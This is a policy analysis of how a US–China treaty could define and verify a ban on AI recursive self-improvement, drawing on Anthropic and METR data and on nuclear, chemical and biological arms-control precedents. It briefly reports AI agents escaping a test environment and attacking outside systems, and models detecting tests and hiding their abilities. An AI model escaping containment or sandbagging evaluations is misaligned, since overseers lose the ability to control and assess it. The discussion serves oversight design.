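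Containment and shutdown controls are easier to check because they are mostly ordinary software outside the model. An inspector could see who has permission to change them and read the record of changes. This could matter at Anthropic, because a company whose AI writes most of its code may have to deliberately keep the AI out of the code that monitors it.

Katten describes one of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked outside systems. The agents got around their containment, which is arguably different from changing it, so drafters would need to cover both. A rule against tampering with controls is worth having, but its main use is to prevent loss of control, and an accident at a company could put its government in breach.

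### What the finished system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a capability definition, which classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of how developers made it. Sanders and Casar have narrowed the definition since their first summary. The version in their later press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Casar also said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", a capability much closer to RSI. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, listed "automated AI development capabilities" among the behaviours that a federal testing programme should report on.

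Inspectors would have to test models on AI research, and the pass mark would largely determine which models are banned. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that in the Anthropic experiment, Claude agents working on an open safety problem improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. In one sense the agents did the research instead of humans, but people chose the problem and the scoring. OpenAI's intern also does work that a researcher would otherwise do. Both companies would have been in breach in September on a broad reading of Casar's phrase, but neither would have been close on a narrow one. A treaty would have to specify the tasks, how long they take an expert, and the success rate at which a model becomes illegal.

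Katten warns that advanced models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. A model that hid its research ability would pass. Timing is also a problem, because inspectors can test a finished model only after it has been built. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping earlier because once a model can automate much of AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. A treaty that relied on capability tests would need to set the limit well below the level the parties fear and have inspectors test models during training.

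### How much compute went into it

Compute is the easiest of these things to measure. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They chose low limits because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. By their estimates, the ban would have covered both DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24.

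Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research, but that would be irrelevant to an inspector applying a compute limit. Under the MIRI limit alone, the company could not train a new frontier model even if people wrote all the code, but it could let Claude design and run small experiments all day. A thousand experiments of 10^21 operations each would use as much compute as one run at the limit, and none would need approval. Drafters could reduce this problem by also limiting the total compute a laboratory uses for experiments.

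METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so inspectors who only counted operations would have missed the acceleration. A strict compute limit adopted early enough would still have kept Anthropic from training the models that sped up its research.

Another version of this approach restricts the chips. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers switch from chips that can train frontier models to "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of them described a pause of perhaps ten years in interviews for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Inspectors could then check the type of chip instead of monitoring everything it did. But someone would still have to monitor existing training chips, and a model running on the new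 chips could continue to write code and propose research.

### How fast AI-led research moves

Anthropic's threshold is the nearest thing to a definition based on speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to more compute or other inputs. A treaty could adopt this test or cap the share of research that AI leads.

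The answer depends heavily on what an inspector measures. The figures below come from Anthropic, CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* and METR's review, as covered in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Company's count |
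| Code per engineer per day | Eight times the level of two years earlier | Company's count |
| AI research and development led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Ratings by the company's own models |
| Productivity of staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Interviews and informal staff polls |
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR's analysis of internal data |

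Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark figure is the best of the five for a treaty, but it is still shaky. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the twofold threshold. METR's overall estimate was about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

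Estimates of the speed-up also rose quickly. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Anthropic's documentation for one model put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 for a later model. METR got 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. An inspector who saw only the public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, so a treaty based on speed would need rules for access to models the public does not know about.

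The inspector would then have to work out how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR's best guess was 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. On this simple accounting, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, so Anthropic would still be below the limit if a treaty banned a doubling caused by AI alone. Anthropic's own test is easier to meet, since it requires a doubling overall and only a plausible link to AI.

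It is still unclear whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models already had. METR also thought the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded that it already had. They disagreed even after a long review by people the company had invited in, which suggests how hard the question would be to settle in a laboratory that was concealing its work.

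A cap on AI's share of research would give a clearer answer in the test case, because 26% exceeds any lower limit. But a company could easily manipulate the measure by having a person write the first paragraph of each research plan and recording the project as human-led.

The redactions show a deeper difficulty with measuring speed, since the evidence needed to prove that one side was going too fast could help the other side speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Under a treaty, those others would include inspectors from the rival country. Speed therefore probably works better as a trigger for talks and closer inspection than as the legal line between compliance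 and violation.

### Whether RSI has begun

Khanna's claim that nobody has the capability yet is mostly consistent with Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry". Khanna means AI that needs no people, which neither laboratory had in September. Amodei means a loop in which AI contributes more and more to the next model while people stay involved, and the 26% figure is a reasonable example of that.

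Amodei (2026) has since made the distinction himself, asking in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wrote that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic likewise said of RSI in June, "We are not there yet", Scientific American reported. If a treaty did not define the term, each government could choose a meaning that allowed its own laboratories to continue.

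Researchers disagree more substantially about how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that research productivity rose 9% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a self-sustaining loop needs 15%. On these figures, AI was speeding up research considerably, but the speed-up would not have kept growing without other inputs, such as more chips.

METR's November findings make a strong loop more likely but don't prove that one exists, because a twofold speed-up doesn't show whether each gain is large enough to produce the next. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and the evidence comes from a single company. TheZvi noted that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even a forecaster that well informed was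 surprised, which is a reason to avoid writing a treaty that works only if today's estimates are right.

### Everyday practices that a ban might cover

A careless definition could outlaw techniques that laboratories have used for years, such as AI-written training code. A ban on autonomous RSI would allow such code if people decide what it should do, review it and choose when to run it. But a ban on any AI contribution would stop frontier development as both companies now practise it. Some supporters of a pause may want that, but they should say so openly.

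A requirement for human approval is harder to apply to training data that a model writes for its successor, because people cannot read it all. At one minute each, a million examples would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Humans could therefore approve only the method for producing the data and a sample of the results, and inspectors would need to accept that.

A treaty should regulate AI graders more strictly. In reinforcement learning, many tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers have another model score the attempts. Those scores shape what the new model learns to pursue, so this is probably the closest that ordinary practice comes to letting one AI set another's objectives. A treaty could permit AI graders if people wrote the scoring rules, compared a sample of scores with their own judgement and prevented the grader from changing the rules.

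Automated tuning is mostly harmless. Software tries many settings for a training run and keeps those that work best, usually without anyone approving each trial. Engineers did this long before AI agents could write code, but a literal ban on improving AI without human approval would forbid it. A treaty could exempt searches within a range that people have fixed in advance. The exemption would not cover an agent that could widen the range or decide to search for something else.

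A treaty would do better to deal with chips themselves than to include AI-assisted chip design in its definition of RSI. Using AI to design a better chip doesn't change any existing model, although it may let later models train faster. Chips also take long enough to design and manufacture for people to notice the work. Including chip design would extend the definition to much of the semiconductor industry for little benefit.

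Open-weight models are the hardest case, because anyone can download one and fine-tune it. An AI agent that retrained a copy of itself on a few rented chips would meet almost any definition of self-modification but use far too little compute to reach the limits above. Inspectors would have no laboratory to visit, and neither government could recall the copies. Sanders and Casar partly address this by including systems that someone can "easily" modify to gain a banned capability, which would make the original developer responsible. In practice, a treaty would have to restrict the release of open-weight models that are good at AI research. That would burden China more than the United States if Chinese companies continued to rely on publishing their models.

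These cases suggest that the treaty should regulate who makes the important decisions. A clause could let AI write code, produce data and grade answers, but require a named person to approve each change to a frontier model's training method and each large training run. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have complied with this clause in September, while a company that handed those decisions to AI would be in breach. The clause would not limit the speed of self-improvement, so drafters who think it is already too fast would need to add a compute limit.

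### Banning research

The MIRI draft goes further and restricts the research itself, whoever does it, because better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 is estimated to have used.

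Some advances are much larger than average. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of typical progress. Researchers might also discover a different way of building AI that needs far less compute, and then a limit on large training runs would hardly matter. If algorithms kept improving, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore present the research ban as a way to avoid much wider surveillance later.

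Their draft would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, with exemptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. This check is sensible, but it would work only on training runs that inspectors knew about.

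At Anthropic, such a ban would stop much of the work that Claude leads and much of what the human researchers do. Scher and colleagues favor restricting research, though they admit that doing so is "normally a bad idea". Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also supports restrictions. According to TheZvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he has called for a pause on frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready.

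One objection is that the ban would violate freedom of speech. Algorithms appear in papers, lectures and published code, and American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. That precedent has limits. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. A treaty would not avoid the problem, since a Supreme Court plurality wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no treaty can free the government from the Constitution's limits. A ban on running certain experiments would be more likely to survive in court than a ban on describing them, but the ideas could still spread.

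Opponents also fear that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and monitor their work. Scher and colleagues accept that risk and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They argue that the current path is worse because it could let perhaps one to ten people control superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting the definite harm of surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

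The other major drawback is that people would lose some of the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a ban lasting decades would delay any cures that depend on more capable models. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and specialised medical tools, which would preserve some of the benefits. But the same algorithm can improve both a model that studies proteins and a model that writes code, so officials would often have to guess how researchers might use a discovery.

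The ban could also slow the safety research that might make it unnecessary. Anthropic's trial waiting period exempts safety work for this reason, and some researchers hope that AI could solve the alignment problem during a short pause. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI in this way an irresponsible gamble, because the AI would have to be either trustworthy already or safe to use despite being misaligned. They may be right, but their own plan also depends on progress in alignment, because they would lift the restrictions only after the field had succeeded for years. Drafters would need to protect safety research without letting a laboratory label ordinary capability work as safety work, even though the two often use the same methods.

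## What earlier arms-control treaties offer

However the treaty defines recursive self-improvement, each government will want to know whether the other is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with nuclear missiles, as other states have with reactor fuel, industrial chemicals and germs. Some of their treaties worked well for decades, but at least one helped conceal a very large weapons programme for more than ten years.

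### SALT and checking from orbit

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972, known together as SALT I. One capped the launchers for long-range nuclear missiles and the other capped defences against such missiles. Moscow rejected inspections because it feared espionage, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each side instead relied on its own satellites and other intelligence tools, called national technical means. These were enough because missile silos are large, take a long time to dig and cannot move. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide their missiles from them.

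In 1983 American analysts used satellite images to spot a serious violation, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile-defence agreement did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

SALT I capped missile launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union built up far more warheads by fitting several to each missile. A treaty that capped only data centres would similarly push laboratories to put more effort into better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

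The promise not to hide things is worth copying. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never approved by the US Senate, extended it to the signals that missiles sent back during test flights. Each side monitored the other's signals, and the treaty banned encrypting them in ways that would impede verification. An AI treaty could likewise forbid the parties to disguise data centres or delete records that inspectors need.

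### The INF Treaty and the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify this, because the missiles were fairly small and their mobile launchers could move at night. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related facility at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories.

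The final treaty was much narrower. Each side could permanently station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk was still making a permitted long-range missile, so the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Both governments knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

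By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles (1,846 Soviet and 846 American) while inspectors from the other side watched. Banning the missiles entirely made checking easier, because a single missile of the banned type proved a violation and nobody had to establish how many there were. Keeping or improving the missiles would also have required testing them at banned ranges, which the other side could track.

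The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a cruise missile banned by the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. Russia denied the accusation. American intelligence found the missile without inspectors, which is good evidence that national technical means can detect violations, but detection did not bring Russia back into compliance.

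The sensor at Votkinsk is probably the best idea an AI treaty could borrow from the Cold War, because it let inspectors check one thing while everything else stayed secret. An equivalent for AI would let inspectors check whether a group of chips was doing forbidden work without seeing the code. But missiles have to leave the factory before anyone can use them, whereas a model can do research inside the data centre where a company trained it.

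### New START and what happened when it ended

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

Under New START, each side declared where its missiles and bombers were and how many warheads they carried, and updated the full database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. To check these declarations, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design as long as the number stayed obvious, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Because the host didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, any false entry risked exposure.

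New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, and by the following year they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

The system then broke down for political reasons. The two governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sharing data, though it promised to keep to the main limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia had complied with the treaty in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*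 reports that American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of that year. The United States therefore still had a reasonable idea of Russia's forces without inspectors, but it could no longer tell whether they were just under or just over the limit.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On 17 February a senior American official denied that there was even an informal "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits, RFE/RL reported. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published by Xinhua, contains no limits on weapons, and none of its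 four points concerns AI.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This fits the INF Treaty, from which the United States withdrew five years after accusing Russia of a violation. It fits New START less well, because Washington publicly declared Russia noncompliant and suspended its own cooperation within months. New START's record supports a narrower conclusion, that the inspections worked while both governments wanted them but no inspection system could have forced Russia to continue.

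### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that states make so few arms-control agreements, despite the money they would save, because inspections reveal too much. Fear of secret cheating alone doesn't explain it, since a state could relieve that fear by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. If proving compliance would reveal so much that a state becomes unsafe, no deal is possible.

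They set this out in a model with one state that might arm secretly and another that monitors it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a deal can deter cheating if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the total benefit that the two states get from having a deal, G is what the cheater gains by acquiring the weapon rather than going without a deal, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

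Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period. The monitoring state then needs at least a 22% chance of catching an unsuccessful attempt. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 62.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why RSI would be difficult to control, since monitoring has to be better the faster a secret programme can succeed.

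Better monitoring usually means more openness. The other condition is that monitoring must not reveal information so useful that the monitoring state would rather exploit it than keep the deal. If detecting cheating requires more openness than states can safely allow, changing the number of inspectors or how much notice they give will not produce an acceptable compromise.

Negotiators between the world wars reached agreement only where they could avoid intrusive inspections. Britain, the United States, Japan and others limited battleships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily find out about a huge ship that took years to build. They failed to limit air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, so verification required intrusive inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.

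Iraq in the 1990s is a more worrying example. United Nations inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same office protected him personally, at a time when the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors even though he no longer had a programme to hide. American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. If China refused to let inspectors into a laboratory, the refusal alone would be weak evidence that it was cheating.

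### Laboratories whose secrets are algorithms

The trade-off could be worse for AI laboratories than for missile bases. A Soviet inspector could not build an American missile from knowing its length, but an AI researcher who learned how a laboratory trained its latest model might be able to use the method as soon as he got home. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, an inspector who learned a year's worth of a rival's improvements would help his own country's laboratories as much as tripling their compute.

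Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report even though METR had no rival laboratory to help, which suggests that companies take seriously the danger of inspections exposing their secrets. Chinese inspectors would presumably see less than METR did.

The severity of the trade-off depends on which definition the treaty uses. To check a limit on large training runs, inspectors need to know how many chips ran together and for how long, which reveals little about the algorithms. To check whether people still make the important research decisions, inspectors have to read experiment logs and interview researchers, which would reveal what a company wants to protect. A ban on types of research would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to understand an algorithm to decide whether it was illegal.

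Coe and Vaynman suggest a few ways to ease the problem. A neutral organisation could inspect both parties and report only whether each had complied, though each would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq. Better sensors could let each side see more from outside. Agreements are easier between open societies, which learn a lot about each other without inspections. This last point is discouraging for a US–China treaty. American laboratories publish risk reports and their employees talk to journalists, so Beijing can learn more about them than Washington can about Chinese ones. The United States felt it had the same disadvantage against the Soviet Union, which is partly why it kept asking for inspections and Moscow kept refusing.

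The paper also notes in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made a ban on mechanised armies much easier to check but required an absurd sacrifice. A ban on all large AI training would likewise be easier to check, because inspectors wouldn't have to establish what each training run is for. Whether that sacrifice would also be absurd depends on how dangerous one thinks further training would be.

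### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is closer to an AI treaty in one important respect. It lets most of its members run a civilian nuclear industry but forbids them to turn any of the material into weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance under a system known as safeguards, which Baker describes in detail.

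Governments first declare all their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, and use cameras and seals to watch it between visits. They organise this work around the "significant quantity", the amount needed for a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to notice a missing significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon, so they visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics say the quantities are too high by a factor of two to eight and that modern enrichment is too fast for these intervals.

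Inspectors can test a random sample instead of measuring everything. If a government has removed material from one container in ten, testing 22 containers gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the affected containers, provided the stock is large and the test reliable. If it has removed material from only one in a hundred, inspectors need to test about 230 for the same chance. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Inspectors could sample chips in much the same way.

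An AI treaty could also define a significant quantity, but it would have to account for both the number of chips and how long they run. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations. In the 30 days between monthly inspections, about 390 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second could exceed that limit. With a year between inspections, 32 would be enough. The treaty would therefore need equipment that monitors the chips continuously as well as IAEA-style visits.

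Safeguards failed badly in Iraq. Until the early 1990s they were designed to check the facilities that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret ones. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear industry and inspectors can ask to visit almost anywhere, sometimes with only 24 hours' notice. More than half of the NPT's non-nuclear members have adopted it.

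The IAEA still depends on intelligence agencies for most of its leads on secret facilities. The agencies find a suspicious building, and the inspectors establish what it is in a way other governments can trust. Baker knows of no major failure where the Additional Protocol was in force. This record is good but not conclusive, since an undiscovered weapons programme would not appear in it.

The Iraqi case matters more for AI than the weighing and sampling do. Inspectors who visited only the data centres that China had declared could find no violations while the banned work went on at a secret cluster. An AI treaty would need some version of the Additional Protocol from the start. However, Baker notes that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones, and the IAEA inspected only some nuclear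 exports before it inspected whole countries. Supporters of an RSI ban may not have decades to build trust this way.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a much larger civilian industry. It bans toxic chemicals and their precursors except for permitted purposes, so the same compound can be legal to make for a pesticide but illegal to make for a weapon. It also lists chemicals in three schedules. The strictest includes nerve agents such as sarin, and a country may hold only small amounts of the chemicals on it in total. The loosest includes phosgene, which companies use in large quantities to make plastics. Factories above certain sizes declare what they make, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of them.

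An RSI ban could use this combination. A general rule would forbid self-improvement without human control, and schedules would list particular activities and the checks for each. Officials could update the schedules as the technology changed, without renegotiating the whole treaty.

By July 2023 OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. A year later, a former Russian spy was poisoned in England with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

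Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government cannot refuse. No member has ever requested one. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help to clear a government that might be guilty. Inspections that governments are afraid to request do little to deter violations, so an AI treaty should make short-notice visits routine.

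The rules for challenge inspections protect secrets through managed access, which lets the host cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take a sample from a pipe, but those at a data centre would have very little left to examine, because the computers are what they came to inspect.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States and the other permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least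 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets without catching cheats. This is a severe case of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Work on a vaccine and work on a weapon can use the same equipment and much of the same knowledge, so inspectors would have learned very little from visits short enough to protect secrets.

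### How AI compares

AI has something in common with each of these technologies, as the table shows.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants; detectors can identify the material | Plants look like ordinary industry; samples can identify agents | Small laboratories can hide the work | Large data centres stand out; algorithms and experiments do not |
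| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Some precursors, many in common trade | Very little; microbes multiply | Advanced chips from a few manufacturers |
| Civilian use | Power and medicine | Very large industry | Medicine and farming | Most of the economy, often on the same chips |
| Copying | Impossible; each bomb needs new material | Recipes spread; agents still need a factory | A small sample can grow into a stock | Models and code copy perfectly at almost no cost |
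| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Faster since genetic engineering | Compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year |

The biggest obstacles to controlling AI are its speed and how easily it can be copied. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the amount left to count.

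A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in the 1970s. If the compute needed for a given level of AI ability fell to a third each year for five years, it would end at 1/243 of the original amount. An equivalent change in bomb design would cut the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium from 8 kg to about 33 g, and the agency would have to redesign its safeguards.

Some researchers therefore think the nuclear analogy is misleading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts from any country can repeat and agree on. No such measurement exists for whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can partly trace what happens inside a neural network, but their methods are not mature enough to settle disputes between experts, let alone governments.

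Inspectors can also use instruments to tell roughly what nuclear material is for. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. But a chip serving customers looks exactly like one running experiments. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. AI's civilian uses are worth so much that governments will resist any limit that affects them.

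Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors can measure the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. In these respects, chips resemble enriched uranium much more than software does. Baker similarly concluded that inspecting AI chips need not be harder than the nuclear inspections that states accepted. But his conclusion depended on someone first inventing secure ways to check how chips are used without exposing private data, and it covered only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips.

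The reply is partly convincing. Governments can count chips, and a country without many of them cannot train a frontier model by today's methods, so the analogy holds for the capacity to build AI. It mostly fails for the research, because a chip count doesn't show what a country is doing with its chips, and RSI also happens in small experiments and in the work of existing models.

### The closest fit

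The IAEA's safeguards, with the Additional Protocol, are the best model for the part of an RSI ban that concerns chips. They allow a civilian industry to continue, combine declarations with random checks, and let inspectors follow up suspicions about secret sites. The drafters could improve on this model by adding a sensor like the one at Votkinsk, which let inspectors check one fact without revealing other secrets.

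The NPT is a poor political model, however. It lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons and bars the other members from having them. Neither government would accept an AI treaty that favoured the other in this way. They would have to inspect each other on equal terms, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, perhaps with an international body to cover everyone else.

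The INF Treaty is less useful as a model for what to ban. It eliminated a class of missiles, so a single surviving missile would prove a violation. RSI is a way of working, and an inspector could see the same engineers, chips and code in a laboratory that was violating the treaty as in one that was complying.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent for banning the research itself. It too bans work that small teams can do in civilian laboratories, and whether that work is legal depends mostly on its purpose. It has the worst record of these treaties, and the attempt to add inspections failed partly because they would have exposed secrets. Drafters who want a ban that inspectors can check should therefore write as much of it as possible as limits on chips and large training runs, and expect to depend on spies, defectors and whistleblowers for the rest.

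## Finding and counting AI chips

A government training a frontier model in secret could hide its code and researchers, but it would still need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock.

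Most verification proposals start with hardware. Inspectors would count new chips as they left the factory, find existing ones, and check how the owners use them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the part most likely to fail.

### Registering chips and sites

The MIRI draft has the most detailed procedure. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents (about 10^15 operations a second each). Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, an amount that cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site its government had declared. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work on the same job.

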